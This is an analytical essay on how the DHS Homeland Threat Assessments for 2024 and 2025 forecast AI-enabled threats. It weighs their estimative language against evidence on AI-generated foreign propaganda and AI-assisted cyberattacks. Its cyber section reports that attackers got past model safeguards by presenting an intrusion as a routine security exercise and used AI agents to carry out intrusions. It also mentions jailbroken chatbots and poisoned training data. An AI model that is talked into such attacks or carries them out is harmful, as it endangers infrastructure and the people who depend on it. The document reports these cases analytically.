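# AI-Enabled Threats in the DHS Homeland Threat Assessments for 2024 and 2025

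## What the assessments are and how analysts read them

The Homeland Threat Assessment is a public report in which the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) describes the threats it expects the United States to face over the coming year. DHS issued the first one in October 2020. The 2024 and 2025 editions are named for the year they forecast, so DHS released the 2024 edition in September 2023 and the 2025 edition on October 2, 2024. In both, the department's analysts warned that artificial intelligence would strengthen foreign influence campaigns, cyberattacks and several other threats. How far readers can rely on those warnings depends partly on the office that wrote them and partly on what its probability words mean.

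### Authors, readers and structure

The Office of Intelligence and Analysis (I&A), the intelligence office at DHS headquarters, writes the assessments. I&A belongs to the US Intelligence Community, a group of 18 agencies and offices that includes the CIA. It also leads the department's network of intelligence offices, which DHS calls the Intelligence Enterprise. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counts nine other members of that network in its *Office of Intelligence and Analysis Should Improve Strategic Oversight of Intelligence Enterprise* (2025), including the intelligence offices of the Coast Guard and Customs and Border Protection. According to the methodology note in the Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Threat Assessment* for 2024, the analysts drew on insights from across the department, the Intelligence Community and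 other "critical homeland security stakeholders."

Readers see little of that material. Most parts of the 2024 edition open with a paragraph of judgments, followed by bullet points with examples and figures. The footnotes define terms but cite no sources. I&A occasionally credits a figure to an agency, as it does with overdose deaths from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It doesn't say where it got the examples about AI.

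DHS writes the assessments for the public and for the federal, state and local agencies that have to prepare for the threats, as ExecutiveGov reported in *DHS Publishes 2025 Homeland Threat Assessment*. The 2020 edition had seven sections and did not rank the threats in them, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Releases First Homeland Threat Assessment*. For the 2024 edition, I&A reorganized the material under four of the department's missions. The public safety section covers terrorism, illegal drugs, foreign disinformation and the harassment of dissidents by foreign governments. The border section covers migration and smuggling. The critical infrastructure section covers hacking, espionage and physical attacks on the systems public life depends on, such as energy, transport, health care and elections. The economic security section deals mostly with Chinese trade practices, stolen technology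 and ransomware. The 2025 edition covered the same four areas.

Before the 2024 edition, DHS used National Terrorism Advisory System bulletins to tell the public how high the terrorism threat was. In that edition, I&A announced that the yearly assessment would become the main regular statement of the threat level, and that DHS would reserve bulletins for specific or imminent threats or changes in the level. The assessment therefore does more than forecast trends, which helps explain why many readers judge it first on terrorism.

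### Where AI appears

The 2024 edition has no chapter or subsection on AI. AI comes last in the executive summary, in a paragraph on how climate change, natural disasters and technological advances could "compound" the other threats. Unlike AI, climate change also gets its own page at the end of the document. The edition discusses AI in its pages on foreign disinformation, in a box on the 2024 election and in its coverage of cyberattacks and espionage. A box on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats has one sentence on it. The pages on terrorism, the border and the economy do not mention AI, even though the economic pages cover ransomware and e-mail fraud at length.

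This arrangement reflects a view of AI as a tool that makes existing adversaries better at what they already do. If that view is right, there is no separate AI threat to forecast, and every claim about AI is a claim about the difference between a campaign that uses the tool and the same campaign without it. That difference is hard to observe, which makes the forecasts harder to check.

I&A kept this framing in the 2025 edition. (The wording of that edition, here and below, comes from press reports and commentaries that quote it, chiefly MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, and Security Management's *U.S. Homeland Security Said Threat of Domestic and Foreign Terrorism Remains High*.) I&A again mentioned technological advances in the same sentence as climate change and natural disasters, this time writing that they had "the potential to exacerbate" other threats, Security Management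 reported. The analysts also wrote that generative AI, which produces text, images, audio, video or computer code on request, would have the "unintended consequence of adding layers of complexity" to those threats, according to MeriTalk.

By the 2025 edition, the analysts expected terrorist groups and domestic extremists to use AI as well. They also treated AI systems themselves as a weak point, since people had persuaded chatbots to break their safety rules and tampered with training data. The language on hacking became more modest. The 2024 edition said AI enabled "larger-scale, faster, efficient, and more evasive cyber attacks", while the 2025 edition, as quoted by MeriTalk, said hackers would use AI to "incrementally enhance" their abilities.

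The Intelligence Community's yearly report on worldwide threats is arranged differently. In the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), AI has its own heading, next to quantum computing, in a chapter on technological challenges.

### What "likely" means

Intelligence analysts express probability with a restricted set of words called estimative language. Conveying likelihood precisely is an old concern. In the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability*, the analyst Sherman Kent recalled an estimate of whether the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Kent thought the drafters had a duty to decide how likely an attack was and then choose words that would give the reader exactly that judgment.

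The current rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts who want to state a likelihood must take their terms from one of two parallel sets, each tied to the same ranges:

| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
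| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

ODNI strongly encourages analysts to stay within one set of terms, and anyone who mixes the two sets must add a disclaimer that paired terms mean the same. The 2024 edition mixes them without a disclaimer. In its summary, AI tools "likely will bolster" adversaries' tactics, and a few pages later they "probably will help" influence campaigns. Readers who know the directive will treat the two words as equal, but others might suspect a difference in strength. Both editions also often use "we expect," which is not on the scale.

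Officially, "likely" means 55 to 80 percent, but analysts may follow that range only loosely. As a member of the Intelligence Community, I&A falls under the directive, though nothing in the 2024 edition indicates that it uses these ranges. A former analyst, writing in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, recalls having written and edited thousands of assessments, of which only "a tiny percentage" used the framework. By this account, analysts choose "likely" because it reads better than a percentage.

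In the summary of the 2024 edition, I&A introduces its AI warnings by saying that the spread of accessible AI tools "likely will bolster our adversaries' tactics." On the official scale, "likely" means a 55 to 80 percent chance, which leaves a 20 to 45 percent chance that the tools would not bolster those tactics. In the next sentence, however, the analysts state as fact that nation-states "are using AI" to make disinformation more believable and that hackers use it to develop new tools. If this was already happening in September 2023, some bolstering was almost certain. The doubt in "likely" is therefore presumably about how large or widespread the improvement would be, and I&A did not commit itself on either point.

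The forecast would be hard to mark right or wrong a year later. Its period is clear, since the edition looks one year ahead, but I&A gave no baseline for how well the adversaries' tactics worked before the tools spread. Anyone checking the forecast would also need a measure and a threshold. The measure could be the number of people who saw a fake story, the cost of a phishing e-mail or the number of breached networks, and these could easily move in different directions. The threshold could be one persuasive fake video or a tenth more victims. A single good anecdote would confirm the forecast as worded, and it is hard to think of evidence that would refute it.

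I&A's analysts can write forecasts that others can check. In the same 2024 edition, they expected fentanyl to remain the leading cause of drug deaths in the United States. The government already counts these deaths, and "leading" sets a threshold. A similar forecast about AI, invented here with an arbitrary figure, might be that by the end of September 2024 investigators will have found AI-generated text in more than half of the foreign influence networks that the large social media platforms remove. ODNI asks for roughly this degree of clarity in its directive, which says analysts should address the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome so that others can later assess the judgment for accuracy. The sentence about bolstered tactics gives a likelihood and, from its context, a timing, but no definite outcome.

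A single forecast, even a well-specified one, is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, because an event correctly rated "likely" still has a 20 to 45 percent chance of not happening. Judging accuracy requires a large batch of forecasts. Of a hundred independent events that I&A calls likely, roughly 55 to 80 should occur. The width of that range also makes accuracy harder to measure. The Brier score, a common measure, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If the event happens, an analyst who meant 80 percent scores (1 − 0.80)² = 0.04, and one who meant 55 percent scores (1 − 0.55)² = 0.2025, about five times as high, though both wrote "likely."

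### How outsiders read the assessments

Most readers do not try to score the assessments' predictions. The technology press has treated the assessments as warnings to people who defend computer networks. The headline of Industrial Cyber's *New DHS threat assessment report sounds alarm on cyber attacks*, about the 2024 edition, included the words "AI-driven malware poses threat to critical infrastructure." The DHS analysts had written more cautiously that hackers "have begun testing" such malware. MeriTalk passed on the 2025 edition's advice that organizations automate more of their defenses. This is a sensible way to use the assessments, since a defender can allocate a budget without a scoreable forecast, but it tends to drop the analysts' hedges. The general press was more concerned with the presidential election, which came about a month after the 2025 edition appeared. Daily Sabah led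 with Russian, Iranian and Chinese use of AI to influence the vote.

Todd Bensman, who writes on border security for the Center for Immigration Studies, a think tank that favors lower immigration, thinks well of the analysts. In a commentary on the 2025 edition's treatment of the border, Bensman (2024) describes their work as the "aggregated, peer-reviewed opinions" of professionals who spend their days reading classified reports. He also finds "a light partisan tint" in it. For example, the analysts partly credited the fall in illegal border crossings to asylum rules that the Biden administration introduced in June 2024. Bensman accepts that crossings fell but argues that a Mexican crackdown had brought the numbers down well before then.

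The 2020 edition discussed violent "anarchist extremists," and readers disagreed about whether that meant Antifa, the anti-fascist movement that President Trump had called a terrorist organization. The Washington Times (2020) reported that the document did not mention Antifa and took this as a departure from the president's line. Bensman (2020) called the same document "highly credible" and thought it gave Antifa perhaps more space than white supremacists.

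The most favorable verdict on accuracy comes from *Failure to Protect*, a July 2026 report by the Democratic side of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that criticizes the Trump administration's record on terrorism. *Failure to Protect* says that 2025 "validated" the 2025 edition's concerns about domestic terrorism. It cites the assassination of the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman, the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk, and a finding that 35 percent of violent events in the first half of 2025 targeted government personnel or facilities, more than twice the rate of 2024. It also cites 408 mass shootings that year, a count that includes much violence besides terrorism. The 2025 edition had forecast that the threat "will remain high." Few people would dispute that it did, but "high" has the same problem as "bolster," because I&A never said what level would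 have made the forecast wrong. The verdict also concerns terrorism, so it doesn't show that the forecasts about AI were accurate.

### The record of the office

None of the audits of I&A described here focused on the Homeland Threat Assessment. The most relevant finding came from GAO, which reported in July 2025 that I&A had lacked a process for finding the right specialists elsewhere in DHS to check its intelligence products. Analysts inside and outside I&A said this had caused errors. This is a real weakness for an assessment that covers subjects as different as fentanyl chemistry and malware. DHS accepted GAO's recommendations, and I&A completed a list of experts in June 2025, too late for either edition. GAO thought it was too early to tell whether the list worked.

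I&A has also had trouble showing whether its work is effective. It tracked 13 performance measures, but GAO's *Office of Intelligence and Analysis Should Improve Privacy Oversight* (2023) found no clear connection between them and the office's strategic goals. I&A also had not assessed whether the questionnaires attached to its products helped it understand what readers wanted. DHS agreed with GAO's recommendations on these issues too.

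The department's own inspector general was harsher. I&A had identified threats before the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, but the DHS Office of Inspector General (March 2022) found that it failed to give its partners "timely, actionable, and predictive intelligence." A separate audit by the DHS Office of Inspector General (July 2022) concluded that deficiencies in I&A's reporting from public sources, such as social media, hindered its ability to warn decision makers. I&A agreed with every recommendation in both reports, and by the time the July audit was published, I&A had done enough for the inspector general to close two of that audit's four recommendations.

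A third inquiry, which bears on political independence, concerned an I&A product on Russian interference in the 2020 election. CBS News reported that Chad Wolf, the acting secretary of homeland security, changed and delayed the product. The inspector general found in *DHS Actions Related to an I&A Intelligence Product Deviated from Standard Procedures* (2022) that DHS had not adequately followed its own procedures. HSToday, a homeland security news site, wrote that the delays and deviations risked "creating a perception of politicization." After its analytic ombudsman reviewed versions of the text, I&A accepted that readers might see the product as politicized.

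Outside government, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, has accused DHS of a practice of "broadcasting unreliable reports" and wants Congress to set stronger legal limits on the department's intelligence work. The center is mainly concerned with civil liberties, but an office that has passed on unreliable reports about Americans also gives readers some reason to ask what evidence supports an unsourced bullet point about AI.

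### The unpublished 2026 edition

In January 2026 the journalist Ken Klippenstein described a leaked draft of the next edition, which DHS had marked "For Official Use Only" and had not released. The draft has the same four sections as earlier editions. In *Leaked Doc*, Klippenstein reads it as evidence of the administration's political priorities and tells his readers that they are the threat it describes. He notes that the draft puts domestic extremists first and adds "class-based or economic grievances" to the list of their motives without defining the phrase.

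The draft only partly supports this reading. A passage that Klippenstein quotes also puts the threat from Americans inspired by foreign terrorist groups at its highest level in five years. I&A was already paying attention to domestic extremists in the 2024 edition, where it counted three fatal attacks by them since January 2022, with 21 deaths, and one attack inspired by a foreign group. The Senate committee staff, who relied on the same leak, thought the draft mostly matched the 2025 edition in its emphasis on lone offenders and small cells but differed on who posed the most pressing danger.

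Klippenstein's account does not mention AI. He lists cyber threats, small drones and the theft of intellectual property among the draft's other subjects, so AI may well appear in passages he had no reason to quote, as it did in earlier editions. The omission reflects what interested him and is weak evidence about the draft's contents.

DHS had still not published the 2026 edition when the Senate committee report came out in July 2026, and no release appears to have followed. The delay matters more because I&A, starting with the 2024 edition, replaced the bulletins with the assessment as the regular statement of the terrorism threat. DHS issued the last alert under the bulletin system in June 2025, and it expired that September, according to The Independent's *DHS hasn't published a threat report since Trump took office* (2026). Tom Warrick, a former DHS counterterrorism official, called the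 silence "baffling" during a war with Iran; DHS replied that federal law enforcement was still giving local officials critical intelligence. In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked for a hearing, complaining that Congress and the public were "in the dark."

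## Synthetic media and foreign influence campaigns

The Internet Research Agency, which aimed Russian propaganda at American voters in 2016, had 400 people producing posts, memes and comments, and at its height it published almost 1,000 items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Generative AI can do much of that work. The 2024 DHS assessment described an "endless supply" of better and "more idiomatically correct" text, along with cheap synthetic images and audio. A foreign campaign could therefore publish more, and its messages would have "a greater aura of credibility."

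I&A forecast that foreign states would use AI and that AI would improve the content they produced. It did not forecast that this content would change Americans' opinions or votes, although readers could easily infer that. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and there is much more evidence that foreign states use AI than that their use of it changes votes.

I&A sorted the material by truth and intent. Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent behind it. Disinformation is false or misleading information created or spread to deceive. Malinformation is verifiable information that an adversary uses maliciously, such as by taking it out of context. AI is most useful for fabricating content, so it matters most for disinformation. Iran obtained documents from Donald Trump's 2024 campaign and leaked them to the media, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Interference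 Interrupted* (2024). If the documents were genuine, the leak was malinformation, which hardly requires AI.

### The examples from 2023

I&A gave three examples of AI already in use. Two of them also appear in the public work of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, so the analysts may have found them there.

They wrote that hundreds of websites had used a chatbot to generate content, some of it false or misleading. *Rise of the Newsbots* (Sadeghi and Arvanitis, 2023) had counted 49 such sites for NewsGuard by May 2023, and the company later found hundreds more. One site reported that President Biden had died in office. But the report described the sites as content farms, which publish clickbait to earn advertising money. They are evidence of how cheap it had become to produce text, but they provide little evidence about foreign governments.

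The Chinese example dates from April 2023, when China Daily, an English-language outlet that Beijing controls, released a video claiming that the United States ran a secret laboratory in Kazakhstan and was studying how viruses pass from camels to humans, in order to harm China. I&A wrote that the site was "using a generative AI platform" when it pushed this claim, which suggests that a chatbot wrote the story. *Beijing Deploys ChatGPT to Advance 'Biolabs' Disinformation Narrative* (Wang, 2023) reports instead that the video showed ChatGPT being asked who had helped Kazakhstan set up the laboratory, and answering that the US Department of Defense funded it. That answer was out of date. The United States had once helped pay for the laboratory, but Kazakhstan owned it and by 2020 was covering the whole cost. The accusation about camels came from a Kazakh political activist who had been making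 it since at least 2021. China Daily used AI in its propaganda by citing a chatbot's answer as evidence, not by generating large amounts of text or more idiomatic English.

The Russian example is a video the state broadcaster RT posted on June 14, 2023. According to MEMRI's *Russia Today Tweets Video Using AI To Mockingly Depict Western Leaders* (2023), it humorously showed Biden, Olaf Scholz, Emmanuel Macron and others trying to think of new sanctions against Russia. I&A called it a deepfake, and it did imitate real people, but RT posted it under its own name as a joke. It fits none of I&A's three definitions well. RT was still using AI imitations of Western leaders in October 2025, when Euronews (2025) examined a clip, labeled as AI-made, in which likenesses of Nicolas Sarkozy and Ursula von der Leyen hint at scandals of their own.

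I&A gave no audience figure for any of these cases, but the trade press still read them as alarming. Nextgov/FCW's *Nation-state actors are exploiting AI for discord and attacks, DHS warns* said that generative AI was giving hostile states "unprecedented capabilities," a stronger claim than any on the edition's pages about influence.

### The election forecasts

In a box on the 2024 election, I&A wrote that Russia, China and Iran would likely step up their influence campaigns as the vote approached. It said they were "likely to use AI technologies to improve the quality and breadth" of operations aimed at Americans. It is easy to check whether they used AI, but harder to check whether it improved "quality," a term as vague as "bolster."

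DHS went into more detail in a separate analysis dated May 17, 2024, which ABC News obtained. *DHS warns of threats to election posed by artificial intelligence* (Margolin and Pezenik, 2024) reported that the analysis covered domestic as well as foreign actors and described specific tactics, such as a fake recording that says a polling station has closed. Its main example was a robocall on the eve of the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, in which an imitation of Biden's voice urged people to save their vote for November. The analysts noted that timing could matter as much as content, because officials need time to debunk a fake. They also warned that a well-timed deepfake could lead people to commit violence. Here DHS did make a claim about effects on the public, but only with "could" and "may," which don't indicate how likely those effects are. Elizabeth Neumann, a former DHS assistant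 secretary, was less guarded and told ABC News that voters wouldn't be able to trust their own eyes.

I&A had a better example for the 2025 edition. Russian actors had used generative AI to create fake websites that looked like American news outlets, according to Hesson, who covered the edition for Reuters. Hesson also reported the edition's claim that Iranian operatives had posed as activists online to encourage protests over Gaza, but did not connect that case with AI. ODNI's *Foreign Threats to US Elections After Voting Ends in 2024* describes a similar approach that did not need AI, in which Iran's intelligence ministry used social media to encourage an American to attend a pro-Palestinian protest in Washington and offered to send money for travel.

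For the year ahead, I&A expected China and Russia to use AI to "improve the scale and scope" of their influence activities, as quoted by MeriTalk. It also expected AI to help hostile states personalize their messages and make them more credible. This forecast was somewhat better than the one a year earlier because scale is easier to measure than the appearance of credibility.

### Whether adversaries used AI

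In ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024), the Intelligence Community reported that Russia had generated more AI content about the election than Iran or China, in text, images, audio and video. Iranian operatives had used AI to help write social media posts and fake news articles in English and Spanish. China was using AI-generated news anchors and profile pictures to stir up arguments over drugs, immigration and abortion, though not in operations aimed at the election result. DHS's 2025 assessment appeared nine days after this update, so its forecast that Russia and China would "continue" to use AI was unlikely to be wrong.

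In July 2024, the Justice Department disrupted a Russian bot farm that used generative AI, and it investigated about 1,000 accounts on X, according to GZERO Media's *Old MacDonald had a Russian bot farm*. An editor at RT had led the bot farm.

The Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, published after the election, gives the most detailed official account. It describes the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organization that worked with the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The center's staff used AI to produce false stories quickly and spread them over a network of at least 100 imitation news sites, so that the stories seemed to confirm one another. They ran the AI tools on their own server because foreign hosting companies would have blocked them. The GRU helped pay for the server and the rent on the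 apartment where it was kept.

In September, ODNI had said that the danger depended on whether foreign actors could get around the restrictions in AI tools, build sophisticated models of their own, or target their content well. An official told reporters that foreign actors were "behind in each of these three areas," according to The Washington Times (2024). Judging by the server, at least one Russian group was working on getting around the restrictions.

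### Whether AI improved their output

DC Weekly, a Russian website that posed as an American news outlet and had invented journalists, allows a comparison of an influence campaign before and after it adopted AI. Until September 20, 2023, its operators copied articles from The Gateway Pundit, RT and other sites almost word for word. That day, in the same month that DHS published the 2024 edition, they began using an OpenAI language model to rewrite stories, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. They sometimes forgot to delete the model's notes, including one about having followed a context that "favors Republicans and Trump while portraying Democrats and Biden in a negative light."

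*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. After the switch, daily output was about 2.4 times as high as in the busier part of the earlier period. (The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so a comparison with those months would have exaggerated the gain.) The paper also measured how varied each article was by estimating the share pᵢ that belonged to each of 28 topics and calculating the entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Entropy is zero for an article on a single topic and rises as an article spreads more evenly over several. The average increased from 0.29 to 0.45. This shows that individual articles became more mixed, which doesn't necessarily mean that the site covered more subjects, but the operators were also drawing on a wider range of sources.

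To test credibility, Wack and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 880 American adults, using ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the main claim. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

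So the operators got more articles without losing quality, but not the extra credibility that I&A expected. However, this was a hard test for AI, because the articles it replaced were plagiarized from outlets that already published in English. A campaign whose own staff write clumsy English would have more to gain. Wack and colleagues also could not rule out that something else changed at the site at the same time. And publishing in volume had been easy before AI. Over the eight months, DC Weekly averaged roughly 650 articles a week, not far below the output of the Internet Research Agency's 400 people, and many of those articles were pasted in.

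In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write copy for them, in an effort to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher who worked on the DC Weekly study, as saying that legitimate outlets were publishing the copy. Editors have more reason than survey respondents to be suspicious, so their acceptance of the copy is better evidence of its quality. But an AI company can detect misuse only of its own products, so OpenAI would not see what a group like the Center for Geopolitical Expertise does on a private server with someone else's model.

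In the 2024 campaign, some of the most conspicuous foreign efforts depended on people and money. According to ODNI, Russian operatives staged a video in which a woman claimed that Vice President Kamala Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run accident. The German Marshall Fund noted that Russia also channeled money to a Tennessee company that hired American commentators. ODNI concluded that AI was helping to "improve and accelerate" parts of influence operations but had not revolutionized them, which was close to what I&A had forecast. An official described AI to reporters, including Lyngaas of CNN, as "a malign influence accelerant, not yet a revolutionary influence tool."

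### The 2026 midterms

The November 2026 midterms fall outside the years the two editions covered, but they test the same reasoning with much better AI tools. On October 20, two videos appeared on X that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of sexual assault. Researchers attributed them to Storm-1516, a Russian operation known for staged videos. It typically films real actors and uses AI to swap their faces, according to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). An account with few followers posted the videos, and 15 suspected bots shared them immediately. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings shared one of them, and it had about 857,000 views within a day. AI probably helped make the videos, but they relied on other people's audiences to spread. Storm-1516 had made similar false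 accusations against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, in 2024.

View counts can overstate a video's real audience. Another Russian network spread deepfakes of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher telling people not to vote for Democrats. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reports that Bloomberg found clips from Russian bots could reach 200,000 views in their first hour and then gain no more, with almost no likes or reposts. Bots were inflating the view counts. The Talarico video may have had a more genuine audience, given who shared it.

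AI also helped spread the accusation when Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated it to users the morning after the videos appeared. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Jessica Brandt, a former director of ODNI's Foreign Malign Influence Center, explains that the systems had absorbed the claim before any authoritative rebuttal existed. She thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited by accident. I&A had warned of a similar problem, tampered training data, but this case required no tampering.

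*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites Pew Research Center data showing that only 8 percent of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Far more people see AI answers without asking for them. About two in five voters had received election details through an AI search summary, according to a political consultants' survey in *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (Xinhua, 2026).

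American campaigns had also become heavy users of synthetic media. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million in the 2026 cycle, compared with $50,000 in 2024, Xinhua reported. According to *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026), some scholars think coverage of AI in elections focuses too much on deepfakes and extreme cases and neglects such routine uses. Foreign fakes now compete with a great deal of domestic AI content, so they may get less attention but also be harder to identify.

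### Whether opinions or votes changed

Neither ODNI nor the Treasury said that AI content had changed votes in 2024. In 2026, Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said there was no sign that foreign states had been able to interfere with the voting process itself, NPR reported. That leaves open whether they influenced voters.

Those who think the danger was overstated can point to the 2024 elections around the world. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), which is separate from the similarly titled DC Weekly study, describes deceptive use of AI in those elections as "limited relative to researchers' expectations." It also notes several exceptions in which people thought fraudulent deepfakes had an impact. Linvill, who tracks these campaigns professionally, told NPR that "it is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever."

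Two laboratory studies from 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, give some reason to worry more. But results about dialogue would apply more directly to a foreign campaign that used chatbots to talk with voters one by one than to a fake news site, which doesn't converse with its readers.

Linvill replies that persuasion may be the wrong thing to measure. He and Patrick Warren, who also worked on the DC Weekly study, examined 11 false stories that Storm-1516 spread about the supposed extravagance of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. They counted posts on X that combined Zelenskyy's name with a word such as "Cartier," which nobody had previously used in connection with him. They told Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, that in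 the week after a story appeared, an average of about 8 percent of all posts about Zelenskyy concerned it. Linvill argues that getting people to talk about a story can be as powerful as changing their minds, because politicians may mistake what people are talking about for what they believe. Members of Congress repeated an earlier false story that Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts.

This is good evidence that the campaign got attention, but the keyword count includes posts that ridicule or debunk a story. It also reflects everything Storm-1516 did, including its use of influencers, so it can't show how much AI contributed. Because Linvill and Warren worked on both this study and the one on DC Weekly, independent replication would be valuable.

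Other possible effects are even harder to observe. Lisa Kaplan, founder of the threat intelligence company Alethea, told NPR that Russian posts late in a campaign are meant to affect who votes by making people angry or afraid. Researchers still disagree about what the Internet Research Agency achieved in 2016, although its posts reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook. A survey the size of the one on DC Weekly would probably miss a shift of one percentage point, and some elections are decided by smaller margins.

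## AI-assisted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure

The damage from a cyberattack is usually easier to observe than a changed vote, because water pressure drops or a power plant shuts down. It is harder to establish whether the attackers used AI and whether they could have carried out the attack without it.

The 2024 assessment says that attackers had "begun testing" AI-developed malware and AI-assisted software development, with targets including pipelines and railways, but it names no incident. The same page does name an attack unrelated to AI, in which the pro-Russian group Killnet claimed to have flooded a US airport with internet traffic in March 2022. DHS may have been protecting a classified source, or it may have had little evidence. "Testing" could also mean anything from a scan of a railway's network to a failed attempt to break in.

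I&A also warned that China was developing AI that could undermine American cyber defenses, including generative programs that support malware attacks. It said spies were using generative AI to improve messages that trick people into disclosing information or clicking on malicious links. This last claim was the most plausible for 2023, when chatbots could already write fluent email. Such messages matter for infrastructure because, as the Department of Homeland Security pointed out, stolen information can help an adversary prepare a later attack.

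The summary stated that AI enables larger and faster attacks, but the page it summarized said only that the new technologies "have the potential to enable" them.

### The 2025 forecast

A year later, I&A expected hackers to use AI to "incrementally enhance" their ability to develop malware, scan for vulnerabilities and build tools to exploit them. It also expected AI to improve social engineering, or tricking people into giving access.

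AI saves a different kind of labor at each of these stages. In social engineering, it can research a target and draft a message in the right language and tone, work that used to limit how many people one attacker could approach. Scanning was already automated, but someone had to read the results and decide which weaknesses to pursue, and a model can do much of that sorting. Developing malware takes repeated rounds of writing, testing and fixing code. A model shortens each round and helps people who could not have written the code themselves.

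In October 2024, a person still generally had to choose the target, judge each result and decide what to do next. "Incrementally" was a reasonable word for tools that sped up separate tasks. It fits AI agents less well, because they can carry out a long series of steps with little supervision.

I&A thought the automated defenses it recommended might counter persistent attacks and reduce the strain on staff, according to MeriTalk. I&A also warned about bypassed chatbot safeguards and said manipulated training data could make it dangerous to build AI models into critical systems.

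### Attacks in which AI did much of the work

Two campaigns from the year that the 2025 edition covered cast doubt on the word "incrementally". Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, told senators about the first in March 2026. Attackers had used an AI tool in August 2025 to extort governments, health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026).

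Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described the second in November 2025. It said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organizations, and it estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. The group succeeded in only a small number of cases.

In July 2026, AI agents carried out an intrusion that reached energy companies. Dream, an Israeli cyberdefense company, found an online archive of 1,395 files documenting it. Over four days, the attackers compromised 85 government accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records, then moved on to a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies, according to TechRadar's *World-first autonomous 'end-to-end' AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers*. Up to eight agents worked at once, ranked possible ways in, and changed tactics when one failed. The operators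 got around the models' safeguards by presenting the intrusion as a routine security exercise, which is the weakness I&A had warned about.

TechRadar identifies the victim as Taiwan and links the attack to China. Dream confirmed neither claim, although the operators' notes were in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. The attackers stole data and credentials, and there was no report of a power cut.

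Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck observed that the agents "invented nothing new." They got in through familiar failures, such as passwords based on employee ID numbers. They searched for unknown flaws but found none they could confirm on the live systems. He was impressed by how they combined ordinary weaknesses, using access to one application to reach others.

By the end of November, DHS's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had responded to "numerous incidents" in which attackers used AI agents to automate stages of an intrusion. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organizations. This is the broadest official confirmation that AI-assisted attackers are targeting American infrastructure. But CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) does not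 say how many incidents there were or describe any damage. It says the tools increase the speed and scale of attacks without changing the attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target.

*CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that Canadian officials dealt with cases in which attackers took less than three hours to get from choosing a target to holding privileged access to its cloud systems. The FBI said that one of the tools, Artex, let people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once. Microsoft had evidence that prominent Chinese state-backed groups were also using Artex. This gives some support to I&A's 2023 warning about China, though the evidence is of groups using a tool, not of a government program to develop one.

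Amazon reported that Chinese hackers had allegedly used another tool, Cairn, to discover a previously unknown flaw while breaking into Asian universities. If the report is right, AI agents have begun to find new flaws rather than only exploiting known ones faster.

Companies that help victims recover from breaches told Reuters that they had seen 30 to 100 percent more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier. AI attack tools were spreading at the time, but the figures cover breaches of every kind. CISA would not tell Greig how many federal agencies the AI-assisted attacks had affected, so nobody outside government can work out how much of the increase is due to AI.

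### Water systems and power plants

The physical disruption of 2026 is the hardest evidence to interpret because officials have confirmed the use of AI in some attacks, but not in any that had visible effects.

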